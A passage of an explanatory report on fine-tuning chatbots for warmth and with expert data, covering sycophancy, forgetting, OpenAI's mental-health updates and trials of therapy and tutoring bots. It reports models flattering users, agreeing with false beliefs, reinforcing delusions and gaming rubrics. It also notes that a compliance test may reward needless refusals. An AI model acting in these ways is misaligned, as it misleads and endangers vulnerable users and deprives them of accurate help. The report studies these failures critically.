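The average increase was 7.4 points, but it depended on what else the user wrote. It was 11.9 points when the message also expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "I think the answer is London". The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which can't describe the typical case because all of it is above the 7.4-point average.

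Sycophancy, or agreeing with users' false beliefs, led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn to link kindness with agreement from human writing, in which people often avoid contradicting each other to be kind.

### Whether warmth or fine-tuning caused the errors

To test whether any fine-tuning would do the same damage, the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Shorter replies explained little of the effect, because warmth still added 7.0 points to the error rate after the researchers adjusted for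 length.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, give the strongest reply. They argue that the study lacked the most obvious control, which is to train on the same conversations without rewriting them at all. They did this with three models of about 8 billion parameters, using 15,870 conversations from the same source. Averaging their results over the three models gives these changes in accuracy:

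| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| MedQA | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Warmth made almost no difference. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the damage came from a mismatch between long, casual conversations in the training data and short factual questions in the tests.

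Their experiment differs from the original in ways that could hide an effect of warmth, so both teams could be right about the models they trained. It used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, and the one small Llama in the original study was also the one that lost general knowledge. It also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had the models answer in their own words, which gives a warm model more room to soften a correction.

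Shi and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence about tone. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests and had GPT-4o answer every prompt twice. One set of answers was always warm, while the other was direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm only for emotional support.

Training on the warm and varied sets did much less damage than training on the casual conversations. On school mathematics, Llama lost 14 points after training on the unedited conversations, but lost only 1 with the warm set and gained 2 with the varied one. The difference is partly because the training examples came from the same kinds of source as the test questions, so these scores don't show that abilities outside the tests survived.

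Constant warmth still lowered honesty on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. After training on the warm set, scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. Models trained on the varied set scored 15, 29 and 7 points higher, respectively, than those trained on the warm set. Since the prompts were identical, a mismatch in the data can't explain the difference.

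Varying the tone of the training data did not eliminate sycophancy. On a separate test in which Llama had to agree or disagree with the user, it resisted sycophancy in 3.7% of cases before training and 9.6% after training on the varied set.

The loss of accuracy in the warmth study therefore came mainly from training for warmth, with some additional damage from fine-tuning itself in small models. Expert guidance did not cause it, because no expert wrote the replies. GPT-4o added warmth to all of them, including answers about code and trivia, which a counsellor probably would not have done. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on replies from skilled therapists, who know how to disagree kindly. Nobody has yet tested whether that would preserve accuracy.

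Current models also struggle to be both accurate and kind. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. Without special instructions, they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. When told to put accuracy first, they became less sycophantic, but seven of the eight failed significantly more often to acknowledge the user's feelings appropriately. In a smaller test with four models, two still became colder when the instruction explicitly allowed warmth.

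### Losing other abilities

New training can damage a model's older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model stores all its abilities in the same set of weights, and fine-tuning adjusts those weights to suit the new examples. Those examples don't penalise changes that ruin other abilities, such as arithmetic.

The losses can be severe. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned small models on false-belief questions, the models' scores on school mathematics collapsed. Shi and colleagues' DeepSeek model dropped from 82% to 55% on similar math problems after training on unedited conversations that nobody had chosen for their tone or content.

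Any fine-tuning can cause a model to forget what it learned earlier, no matter who supplies the examples. Expert data may carry a higher risk than most training data because experts' time is expensive, so the datasets tend to be small and narrow. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that even a small dataset and relatively few training steps can cause forgetting.

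The most common remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes some of the model's earlier training data with the new examples. If an update damages the model's arithmetic, for example, the loss on the old data rises and training corrects the damage. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting in both base and instruction-trained models. Replay can't prevent all forgetting, because a model of fixed size has limited capacity.

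Many developers fine-tune a model whose original data they have never seen. They can instead use public web text or examples the model generates before fine-tuning begins. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes using model-generated examples along with part of the original post-training data, which the base model's developer had published.

A second remedy is to penalize the model for drifting from its earlier predictions, as Bridgewater's training did. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay* combines this kind of penalty with replay of web text, and reports settings that greatly reduced forgetting without making the new task harder to learn.

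Replaying general data may even improve the new skill. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites an experiment by Kotha and Liang in which replay made the target data up to 2.06 times as efficient. At best, a developer could reach the same result with about half as many examples. That figure comes from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, so the reduction could be quite different for a few hundred expert examples.

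The training method also matters. Reinforcement learning did not cause the same collapse in Lu and colleagues' models. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay* cites work in which Shenfeld and colleagues also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning.

The beneficial-trait experiment combined reinforcement learning with 95% standard data. This may be one reason it caused so few losses, but Jagadeesh and colleagues did not test other proportions.

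*The Finetuner's Fallacy* points to evidence that a model can start getting many questions wrong that it used to get right, while its overall accuracy stays the same because it improves on others. A hospital that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own clinicians' replies would therefore need to compare the chatbot's answers to the same questions before and after training, especially where a new error could hurt someone.

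None of these remedies fixes a poorly chosen training objective. Shi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward empathy in Qwen2.5-7B, with extra rewards for length and quality. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty declined. This was a single run on one small model, but it suggests that reinforcement learning, which usually causes less forgetting, can still make a model less truthful when the reward gives too little weight to truth.

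## Measurements of chatbots in use

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing about a model and measured the effect. Companies rarely change only one thing when they update a chatbot. A new version of ChatGPT may combine new training data, safety filters and product features, and only OpenAI can measure how it behaves with real users. Outsiders can test the finished product, but they can't remove one change at a time to find out which helped.

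### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what went wrong.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A thumbs-down usually indicates a real fault, but users also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

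Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Several were more worried about its tone, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

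OpenAI therefore used user ratings twice, first as a training reward and then as a reason to release the update. The second use was unlikely to catch an error caused by the first, since both favoured agreeable replies. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated tests and user trials more weight than the experts' checks.

The episode shows that experts can sense a fault that users reward, much as the expert readers in the writing experiment disliked excerpts that general readers preferred. It doesn't show that expert-guided training would have prevented the flattery, because the testers were experienced model designers, not clinicians, and they judged a finished model instead of helping to train it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over concerns like the testers', even when the user trials look good.

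### The October 2025 update

Clinicians were much more involved in OpenAI's next attempt to improve ChatGPT's behaviour in personal conversations. On 3 October 2025, the company updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, to self-harm and suicide, and to emotional reliance on the chatbot.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed, out of a network of nearly 300 clinicians. They wrote ideal replies, analysed the model's replies, rated the safety of replies from different models and advised on the general approach. OpenAI does not say how many did each job or how their work was used in training. The company also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad replies. Outside experts reviewed these guides.

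In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts, and asks how to make it stop. The updated model acknowledges the fear and replies, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It then suggests calming exercises and talking to a doctor, a friend or a mental health professional. To reply this way, the model has to treat a question about aircraft as a sign of distress.

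OpenAI published three sets of results:

| Area | Undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Automated compliance score, August GPT-5 → October GPT-5 | Estimated failures in live traffic compared with August GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe symptoms | 39% fewer (677 replies) | 27% → 92% | 65% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% fewer (630 replies) | 77% → 91% | 65% fewer |
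| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer (507 replies) | 50% → 97% | About 80% fewer |

The automated scores count successes, while the other two columns count failures. To convert them:

reduction in failures = (new score − old score) / (100 − old score)

For severe symptoms, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. Failures fell by 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. If the human standard is zero failures, these reductions are also the share of the gap closed. That standard is probably too high, given how often the clinicians disagreed with one another.

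### Why the clinicians' figures look smaller

The 89% reduction for severe symptoms and the clinicians' 39% have different baselines, so the larger figure does not necessarily mean a better result. The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, and the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. For example, if GPT-4o gave undesired replies in 40 of 100 conversations, the August GPT-5 in 60 and the October GPT-5 in 24, the same October replies would be a 40% reduction from GPT-4o and a 60% reduction from the August model.

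The clinicians' percentages also leave out how often either model failed. A 39% reduction could mean a fall from 80% of replies to 49%, or from 20% to 12%. A 49% failure rate would still be a serious problem, while 12% might be close to the lowest rate measurable, given that clinicians disagree with each other.

The automated scores measure something narrower than good care. OpenAI's blog post describes them as compliance with desired behaviour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports matching scores for severe symptoms and emotional reliance, and defines the measure as whether the model avoided content that OpenAI's policies forbid. A bland reply or a refusal could pass such a test, so the 97% for emotional reliance, like the perfect score in the beneficial-trait experiment, may include some unhelpful refusals.

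OpenAI used its taxonomies to teach the model and to track its progress. This makes sense if the taxonomies are right, but a model can learn to satisfy a written standard in ways its writers didn't intend, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with rubrics. The clinicians' ratings are a better check for this problem, although the raters came from the same network that helped with the training.

The choice of test cases probably exaggerates the improvement too. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score low. Stanford researchers saw the effect of such selection when they replayed real conversations in which chatbots had behaved harmfully. GPT-4o had produced most of the original replies, yet it behaved substantially better when given the same messages again. Differences in memory or hidden instructions may explain part of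 that change.

The addendum has two self-harm scores instead of the blog post's one. They rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for conversations about intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for requests for instructions. Failure rates therefore fell by 47% and 44%, respectively, somewhat less than the 61% calculated from the blog post. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

In the addendum, scores also rose in eight of the nine categories outside the three areas, including harassment, hate and personal data, and the average change across all nine was 5 points. This could be transfer from the mental-health work, but ordinary safety training could have had the same effect, and OpenAI does not list what else changed between August and October. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. These losses are small but in the same direction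 as those in the experiments on warmth.

### Failures in live traffic

The estimates from live traffic come closest to what users experience. OpenAI explains in its system card for GPT-5.1, the next model, that offline tests resemble a worst case. They typically consist of very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly, so a score of 92% on such a test doesn't mean that 8% of distressed users get a bad reply.

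Real cases are hard to find, however. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 90 of those 100 and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other messages would raise about 1,000 false alarms, which would be more than nine in ten of the messages it flagged. A fall in failures among flagged messages might therefore mostly reflect better replies to people who were not ill. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives, but it has not published the detector's error rates.

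Besides training the model, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It attributes the 65% fall for self-harm to the improved model and additional safeguards together, so the clinicians' teaching could have contributed much less than that.

Even rare failures affect many people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that the 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania amounted to about 560,000 people, out of 800 million weekly users at the time. It also points to a conflict of interest. Users who feel attached to a chatbot use it more, and OpenAI both profits from that use and decides which replies count as encouraging unhealthy reliance.

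### Risk that emerges over time

Some messages are alarming only because of what came before them. For example, a user might write on Monday that he wants to hurt a colleague, then open a new conversation on Wednesday and ask when his office car park is usually empty. The question is harmless by itself, and a model without access to Monday's conversation has no reason to treat it with caution.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two changes, announced in May, for dealing with such cases. The company trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up and to interpret later requests with those signs in mind. It also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier conversations. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time and only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists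 and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long to keep using it.

OpenAI reports these improvements in how often the model gave the intended safe reply:

| Where the warning signs appeared | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the same long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| In separate conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

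Without the starting scores, readers cannot tell how good the replies have become. If these are relative improvements, a 50% improvement could be a rise from 60% to 90%, which would remove three quarters of the failures, or from 20% to 30%, which would remove only an eighth.

The first row is better evidence about training than the second. Within a single conversation, the model normally has access to the earlier messages, so its main difficulty is recognizing that they matter. Across separate conversations, it lacks the earlier information until the summaries supply it. OpenAI also trained the model to use the summaries, so the second row combines the effect of training with the effect of the added information.

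OpenAI would have to test four versions of the model to separate the effects of training and summaries, with training alone, summaries alone, both and neither. It has not published such a comparison. *AI Psychosis* (2026) provides some independent evidence that information alone can help. Researchers simulated long conversations between delusional users and three models, including GPT-5. When the models' replies took account of a running score of how delusional the user's language had become, the simulated users drifted much less.

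Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Inaccurate summaries carry their own risk. For example, a false note that someone had threatened a colleague could make ChatGPT suspicious of an innocent question. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without summaries, but that test would probably miss such a rare mistake.

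### Independent tests of replies to delusions

Plaintiffs in the United States allege that ChatGPT damaged users' mental health. A California court has combined some of these cases into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Even if courts uphold the allegations, they won't show how often the chatbot fails. Several research groups have tried to measure that with scripted or simulated users.

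The earliest of these tests was run on the model that OpenAI replaced. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen et al., 2025) compared ChatGPT's replies to psychotic messages with its replies to similar ordinary ones. The odds of an inappropriate reply were about 9 times as high for the psychotic messages with GPT-5, 14 times as high with GPT-4o, and 43 times as high with the free version of ChatGPT. The uncertainty is large, with 95% confidence intervals of 4 to 21 for GPT-5 and 6 to 37 for GPT-4o.

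The Washington Times (2026) reports that when a user suspected her husband was not really himself, the chatbot offered to help her "spot the clues". It gave a much more grounded answer to another user, who wanted to confront her husband about a possible affair. The researchers ran these prompts in August 2025, before OpenAI's October update, so the results support OpenAI's view that the earlier GPT-5 needed work but can't show whether the update succeeded.

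A Princeton study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less and referred users to outside help more appropriately, but it was still sycophantic and rarely challenged the user. The study found that results differed between ChatGPT's ordinary interface and the programming interface that most studies use, and that the same model could behave differently when tested at another time. Laboratory scores may therefore poorly predict how the app behaves for users.

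In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that were available after the October update. In November and December 2025, they sent each model the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. The imagined user is isolated and short of sleep, and his unusual experiences gradually develop into psychotic ideas that involve the chatbot. Four trained psychology students rated whether each reply treated the situation as a mental health problem. The researchers also recorded when each model first advised the user to use the chatbot less or stop.

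| Model | First treats it as a mental health problem | Does so consistently | First advises less use of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | Day 28 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | Never |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Day 24 | Never |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | Never |

Both versions of GPT-5.1 recognised the problem at least a week before GPT-4o did, which fits OpenAI's claim of progress. But they didn't respond consistently until the fourth week or just before it, and they never suggested a break from the conversation. They kept reassuring the user and presenting themselves as the user's helper.

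This may be what OpenAI's training aimed for. Its model reply to the user who feared the aircraft ends by offering to keep talking and asking what feels most frightening. One clinician might see this as keeping a frightened person in contact with help, while another might object that the chatbot is part of the delusion. Sterna and colleagues also criticise the opposite extreme. They say Claude Haiku 4.5, which advised the user to disengage on day 3, turned to medical explanations too early. Their test therefore measures differences in approach as well as skill.

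The study has only one conversation for each model, and the scripted user never reacts to the replies. GPT-5.1 also differs from GPT-4o in much more than its mental-health training, so the earlier recognition could come from greater general ability.

Longer conversations produced a similar ranking. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with a user who believes reality is a computer simulation. It compared replies to an opening message with replies after 50 turns and after all 116. GPT-4o was among the riskiest models, according to 404 Media, and GPT-5.2 was more likely to challenge the delusion. The Stanford researchers, however, found no steady improvement from older to newer models across all the kinds of harmful behaviour they measured.

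In these tests, OpenAI's newer models generally handled delusions better than GPT-4o. None compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 on the same conversations, which would be the most direct test of the clinicians' contribution. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.2, so the results can't confirm the improvements OpenAI reports for GPT-5.5 Instant.

### Later models and self-harm

An improvement in one model may not survive in the next. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) measured how often three of OpenAI's models gave harmful replies in three risky areas:

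| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Substance abuse | 31% | 54% | 45% |

On another test in the study, GPT-5 gave no direct answers to the six most dangerous questions about suicide. GPT-5.1 answered them directly 13.7% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 0.2% of the time. GPT-5.2 had reversed almost all of GPT-5.1's decline on this test, but not on the first one.

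The study's main aim was to compare general models with Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support, and Ash gave harmful replies much less often. Researchers without a product in the comparison need to confirm the study's figures. If the figures are right, a single before-and-after comparison such as OpenAI's is weak evidence of how later models behave, and OpenAI would have to repeat its clinicians' ratings with each release.

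### Triage advice from ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. Within days of the launch, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it could tell how urgently people needed care. The researchers wrote 60 cases and gave the chatbot 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to care, and whether someone had played down the symptoms.

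The result that received the most attention was that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. That figure covers only two conditions. The chatbot recommended too little urgency in 28 of 32 replies about worsening asthma and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In a separate set of 128 replies about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, it sent every patient to the emergency department. It also told 65% of people who could safely have stayed at home to see a doctor.

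An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The objection has some force because the prompt required the model to answer with a single letter, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department), even if it would normally ask a question first. Physicians' criteria in HealthBench reward asking for missing information.

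Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic version of the same cases to six general models and changed the format. For the four emergency cases behind the 52%, the rate of insufficient urgency varied widely:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Insufficient urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
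| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Free text looked worst partly because of the marking. Every failed free-text answer was marked C, meaning the patient should see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go straight to the emergency department if their blood sugar was high or they couldn't measure it. The asthma case accounts for most of the 33 failures, and a physician who reviewed a sample disagreed with the original study's view that it was an emergency.

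The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health endangers its users. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and their results don't show that it is safe. They also didn't run a fairer test, in which the patient answers the model's questions in a conversation.

The format can't easily explain another of the original findings, because the researchers compared replies in the same format. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of replies when the message included, for example, someone's remark playing down the symptoms, and in 3.3% when it didn't. A careful doctor would give some weight to what a relative had noticed, but would not judge how urgent the case was on a bystander's reassurance alone.

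The alerts that direct users to a suicide crisis line were also unreliable. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes them as "inverted relative to clinical risk". An alert appeared in 16 of 96 replies (17%) to people who had identified a method of suicide and in 25 of 128 replies (20%) to people who had not. Because these rates are so close, they are better evidence that the alerts were inconsistent than that they were inverted.

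In one scenario, the alert appeared all 16 times when a person described suicidal thoughts and a method, but never when the same case also included vital signs and laboratory results. The written advice was much more consistent, recommending too little urgency in only one of 64 replies to the two clear-cut psychiatric cases. The alerts and the advice evidently don't depend on the same judgment, so training the model to give better advice would not necessarily make the alerts more reliable.

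## Trials with patients, students and the public

A scripted test ends with the chatbot's reply, but whether the reply helps depends on the reader, who may misunderstand it, ignore it or close the app. To find out, researchers have to give the chatbot to people and record what happens to them, such as whether their depression eases or whether they can solve the next problem alone. People in a trial also describe their own situation. The researchers who tested ChatGPT Health wrote out every symptom for it, but a real patient may not know which symptoms matter.

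### How context gets lost between a person and a model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to deal with medical scenarios as they would at home. In one, a student at the cinema with friends suddenly gets a very severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

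The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Nobody supervised the conversations, which took place between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
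|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, the rate of identifying a relevant condition was 26 percentage points lower when the models talked with participants than when they worked alone, and it fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using chatbots. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

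Missing information explains part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only some of the important facts. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

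The second loss occurred because people couldn't tell which suggestions to trust. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people did little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

Doctors learn to ask for the symptom a patient hasn't mentioned and to make clear which possibility matters most. Training on their judgments might therefore help models do the same, but this study can't show whether it would, because it compared general models with ordinary methods such as internet search. The participants were also acting, so they had no symptoms to check and less reason to worry about a wrong answer.

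The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' success on a scenario also did not predict how well people would do on it. Developers who train or test a chatbot on simulated users may therefore miss the difficulties real users have.

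### A therapy chatbot compared with a waiting list

Dartmouth College built Therabot, a therapy chatbot, using expert dialogues between therapists and patients. The dialogues follow cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, identifies the underlying models as Falcon-7B and Llama 2 70B, both from 2023.

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 210 adults to the chatbot, Therabot, or a waiting list. The participants were recruited through online advertisements and had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, the Therabot group received daily prompts to talk to the chatbot, and they could keep using it for another four. Those who used it sent an average of 260 messages and rated their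 relationship with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist.

Symptoms of all three conditions fell more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average reductions among Therabot users of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. People often join a trial when they feel particularly bad and would have improved somewhat anyway, so the chatbot's effect is the difference in improvement between the two groups.

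Staff supervising Therabot during the trial intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that a person reviewed every message before the user received it, but OwnYourAI describes staff intervening after messages had gone out. In either case, the trial tested a supervised chatbot, and Dartmouth reports that the researchers warned such systems can endanger people in a crisis without clinicians' oversight.

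The waiting list is a bigger problem for judging the training. People on it had no chatbot, so the result combines the effects of the expert dialogues, daily reminders, attention and having something to talk to. An ordinary chatbot might have provided much of the same benefit.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) included the missing comparison with a general chatbot, though it tested a different product. The trial randomly assigned 147 adults to three weeks of ChatMind (a therapy app), ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment. ChatMind's developers had adapted a general model with structured prompts rather than fine-tuning, so the trial was closer to a test of expert prompting than of post-training. It took place between November 2024 and early 2025, and ChatGPT mostly ran on GPT-4o.

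On a 27-point depression questionnaire, scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind than with no treatment (d = 0.47), and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (d = 0.44). The difference between the two chatbots was 0.19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 in ChatGPT's. Without the ChatGPT group, the researchers would still have found a significant benefit from ChatMind and might have credited it to the therapy method.

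That interval is wide enough that either chatbot could have a useful advantage. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The trial also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, so the result may not apply to patients like Therabot's. The chatbot Nancy did beat ChatGPT in a trial by Zhu and colleagues, but that trial also compared two different products.

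Pooling more trials doesn't solve the problem if most of them have the same kind of control group. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combines ten studies and finds a moderate benefit for depression (d = 0.40), but almost none for anxiety in eight studies (d = 0.03). *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* finds a similar average benefit for depression (0.46), but the confidence interval includes zero. Its 11 trials varied so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from a very large benefit to some harm. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan for reviewing how researchers choose these control groups.

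### Tutors and trained models in the classroom

LearnLM is a family of Google models fine-tuned for teaching. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) tested a version based on Gemini 2.0 Flash with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The pupils used Eedi, an online mathematics platform, for seven weeks in May and June 2025.

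The researchers assigned 91 pupils to receive a pre-written hint whenever they got the first question in a unit wrong. The other 74 received tutoring by text chat, and the platform randomly chose a human tutor or LearnLM for each session. Seventeen experienced teachers did the human tutoring and also checked every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it.

| Outcome after help | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
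|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the original mistake | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row best measures learning, since pupils answered that question without help. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points (95% credible interval −1.4 to 12.4). The researchers calculated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better, but the data are also consistent with no difference. Their term for this result, "knowledge transfer", refers to what the pupils learned, not to whether LearnLM's training helped it with other tasks.

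Eedi's questions link each wrong answer to a common misconception, and LearnLM's prompt included the one that the pupil's answer suggested. The prompt also contained the correct solution, the pupil's predicted score and examples of good tutoring. LearnLM therefore had to work out how to respond, but it was spared the difficult task of diagnosing the misconception from the answer alone.

The teachers' edits give some idea of the gap that remained. They sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, and found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Of the drafts they changed, 44.3% needed a different pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. Another 19.5% needed a change of tone or persona. One teacher wanted to greet a pupil she had already helped twice, but the prompt contained no record of earlier sessions. More training could help a model notice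 impatience, but it couldn't tell the model about sessions missing from the prompt.

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of expert-guided training, because no pupil worked with ordinary Gemini using the same prompt. The supervising teachers also improved about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, so the pupils' results partly reflect the teachers' work. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a larger trial in Sierra Leone that also doesn't isolate this effect. It assigned 48 mathematics classrooms either to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons or to continue with standard teaching.

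General models can teach well with much less preparation, at least for one exam. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 AI tutors taught students for the GRE, an entrance exam for postgraduate courses. The study analysed 2,383 students, who in summer 2026 spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos. The AI tutors had brief prompts and no human supervision.

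Students with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos. They improved by 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, and the 90% confidence interval, from −2.18 to 1.03, fell within the 4.09-point margin the researchers had set for equivalence. The researchers could not establish equivalence for the verbal section alone. The pooled test had fewer than two degrees of freedom, probably because a few human tutors taught many of the students, so it is weak evidence about human tutors in general.

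StudentBench doesn't show that training by teachers is unnecessary either. Since the UK trial began, Google has built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its Gemini models, and several of the AI tutors in StudentBench were Gemini models. A general model may already have had the expert training that researchers want to test, and only its developer can supply a version without that training.

### Trained and untrained versions of one model

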